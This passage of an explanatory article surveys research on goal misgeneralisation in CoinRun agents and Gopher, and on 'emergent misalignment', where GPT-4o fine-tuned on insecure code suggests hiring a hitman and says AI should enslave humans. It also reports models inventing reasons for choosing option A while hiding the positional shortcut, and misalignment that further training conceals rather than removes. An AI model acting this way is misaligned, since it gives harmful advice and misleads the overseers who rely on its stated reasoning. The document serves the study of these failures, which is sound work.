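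They may not need many. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 of them, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. Suppose an agent never fails a level, always goes to the end, and hits a misplaced coin 55% of the time. With this training set, its average reward is

10 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.55) = 9.91

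while an agent that always gets the coin averages 10. A difference of less than 1% in reward was apparently enough to change what most agents learned.

Such a small difference isn't always enough. In another game, the researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When they then let the cheese's position vary within an area around the corner, the agent kept targeting the corner until that area was quite large.

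### Which features should developers vary?

More varied training removed the ambiguity in CoinRun because the researchers knew what the ambiguity was. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) successfully repeated this fix in *Goal Misgeneralization*, but they describe anticipating every relevant kind of variety as a core difficulty. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the Covid pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. During training, booking a restaurant and arranging what she preferred would have earned the same approval. Few developers in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

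One experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that feedback in the new conditions may not help. DeepMind researchers had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order it had to discover. In training, a partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order. The agent still navigated well, but it kept following the partner and collected one penalty after another, even though its inputs included its past rewards. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

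Better general abilities don't necessarily correct a system's aim. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a model of how the world works and a separate model of what is worth achieving. If the model of what is worth achieving is wrong, improving the model of the world only makes the system better at reaching the wrong goal.

Developers can also change how training treats rare cases. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), training for the best average result over a fixed set of situations can cause goal misgeneralisation. The paper instead tests minimising the largest expected regret, the difference between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. In the CoinRun example, an agent that goes to the end loses only 0.09 points on average, but it loses all 10 on a level where it misses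 the coin, so training against the worst case gives that level much more weight. The method reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it. It also needs levels in which the coin has moved. A game's level generator can supply these, but no comparable generator covers all the ways offices differ.

### Language models can learn the position of the answer

These agents were small networks trained from scratch, and researchers designed many of the situations to produce the effect. Shah and colleagues note that such examples provide little evidence about how often the effect occurs in practice.

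Researchers found one such case in Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first", although the instructions ruled out the second by telling the model to give the value once it knew all the variables.

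*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer parallel to CoinRun. The right answer to every multiple-choice training question was option A. Each label was correct, but the model learned to choose by position. The paper also cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers only reordered the examples in a prompt so that the answer was always A. Models invented reasons for choosing A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%.

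A developer who knows about this problem can shuffle the options, but a wrong aim is much harder to find in an agent that works for hours on open-ended tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, considers reward models that check each intermediate step instead of only the final answer. The evidence for them comes mostly from mathematics, and the survey notes that it doesn't show they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long series of steps. An assistant could compare rents correctly, email the right landlords and fill in every form without a mistake while trying to rent an office that the manager doesn't want.

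### Insecure code and answers about enslaving humans

Conversely, training a general model on a narrow task can change its behaviour almost everywhere. Fine-tuning often causes forgetting, but in this case the model acquires new behaviour that its developers never trained. A research team reported the effect in February 2025 and called it "emergent misalignment". Misaligned behaviour, such as deception or harmful advice, conflicts with what developers and users want. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) summarises those first results and adds new ones.

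The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without disclosing the flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman, and it said that AI should enslave humans.

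The researchers trained other models for comparison:

| Training data | Result on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | Misaligned answers 20% of the time |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, which the user had asked for, for example to teach a class | No similar effect |
| Examples of obeying harmful requests | More obedience to such requests, but no similar effect |

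The third row is the most informative because the code is the same and only the request differs. It suggests that the flaws themselves don't cause the effect, and Betley and colleagues think what matters is the intent the examples imply.

The rate was close to zero in weaker models and about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. Training on number sequences instead of code had a similar effect, mainly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. A model instructed to be "evil and misaligned" had produced these sequences, which were full of numbers such as 666. The effect also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained, so it doesn't depend on a developer's earlier safety training.

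Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation because the harmful answers serve no particular goal. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups the two as unintended generalisation. Either way, a developer who specialises a general model can't assume its other behaviour will stay the same, and has to test the model far outside the speciality.

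### Why does the effect spread?

One explanation is that a pretrained model already represents many kinds of character because its training text contains so many. Betley and colleagues describe work from 2025 that identified a "toxic persona" feature in a model. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active on unrelated questions. It may be easier for training to make the whole character more likely than to teach the model to write insecure code but remain helpful otherwise. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports a similar argument from other researchers, who found that the broad solution was more stable and fitted the training data better than a narrow one.

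Two results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) are consistent with this. The researchers varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned in general, and found no strong example. They also found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The pattern of misalignment therefore seems to depend partly on what the model learned in pretraining.

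### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that the original team picked its eight main questions after seeing interesting answers to them. The rate was 20% on those eight questions, compared with 6% on the 48 questions the team had chosen in advance.

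Schreiber and Goldstein argue that developers can avoid misalignment by stopping training early. In the runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before it did. Betley and colleagues had concluded from a 32-billion-parameter model that early stopping was unlikely to work, so whether it works may depend on the model. Developers who stop early would still need to test broadly, because Schreiber and Goldstein found each stopping point by comparing the model's answers to 240 prompts on subjects such as deception and violence with those of a matching model trained on secure code.

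A broader measurement comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions from the training domain. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a rise from 50% to 70% scores 0.4, because it covers two-fifths of the remaining distance to 100%. The average ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts scored close to zero.

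The two studies' findings on model size conflict less than they seem to. The largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect. The insecure-code dataset also produced almost no misaligned answers to the original eight questions in these smaller models, while some other datasets had large effects.

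The two newest models in the study were the least affected, which might mean that developers have made models more resistant. But the fine-tuning method modified only part of Qwen3.8-27B, which has an unusual design, and this may explain its score. Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model, also lost 6.67 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence.

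Further training can hide the effect without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers retrained models that had been trained on insecure code, using up to 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless answers. Misalignment fell substantially on the standard questions, but some remained when a prompt resembled the original code examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a model almost at once, but the good and bad answers differed in length. After the researchers matched the lengths, training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Several groups have reproduced the effect, but these results leave it uncertain how large and how permanent it is.

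### Do pretrained models infer the intended aim better?

The CoinRun agents could learn what people wanted only from screen images and a score. A model pretrained on the web has been trained on many descriptions of games, and its developers can tell it to get the coin. We might therefore expect it to adopt the intended aim more often when the examples are ambiguous. Shah and colleagues give this view some support, noting that larger scale and pretraining often make systems more robust.

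The insecure-code experiments contain better evidence. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to teach a class, the model learned to write it without becoming broadly misaligned, so the stated purpose limited what the model learned from the examples. A CoinRun agent has no input for a stated purpose. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also suggest that a current model can work out an aim without being told, at least when the level number shows whether it is making progress.

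But the same ability can make the problem worse. Without the explanation about the class, GPT-4o's answers changed as if the examples came from a malicious assistant, and the more capable GPT-4.1 was affected more. Pretraining gives a model many more ways to interpret its examples, including some that a small agent could never learn. Pretraining also didn't stop Gopher from asking "What's 6?", though Gopher is an old model and had only ten examples.

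A direct test would be to give models with different amounts of pretraining the same ambiguous training, then change the conditions and count how often each one pursues the intended aim. In 2022 Shah and colleagues called for research on how goal misgeneralisation changes with scale. The later studies of insecure code compare models of different sizes, but those models also differ in data, design and earlier fine-tuning, so the studies can't show how much of the difference in results is due to pretraining.
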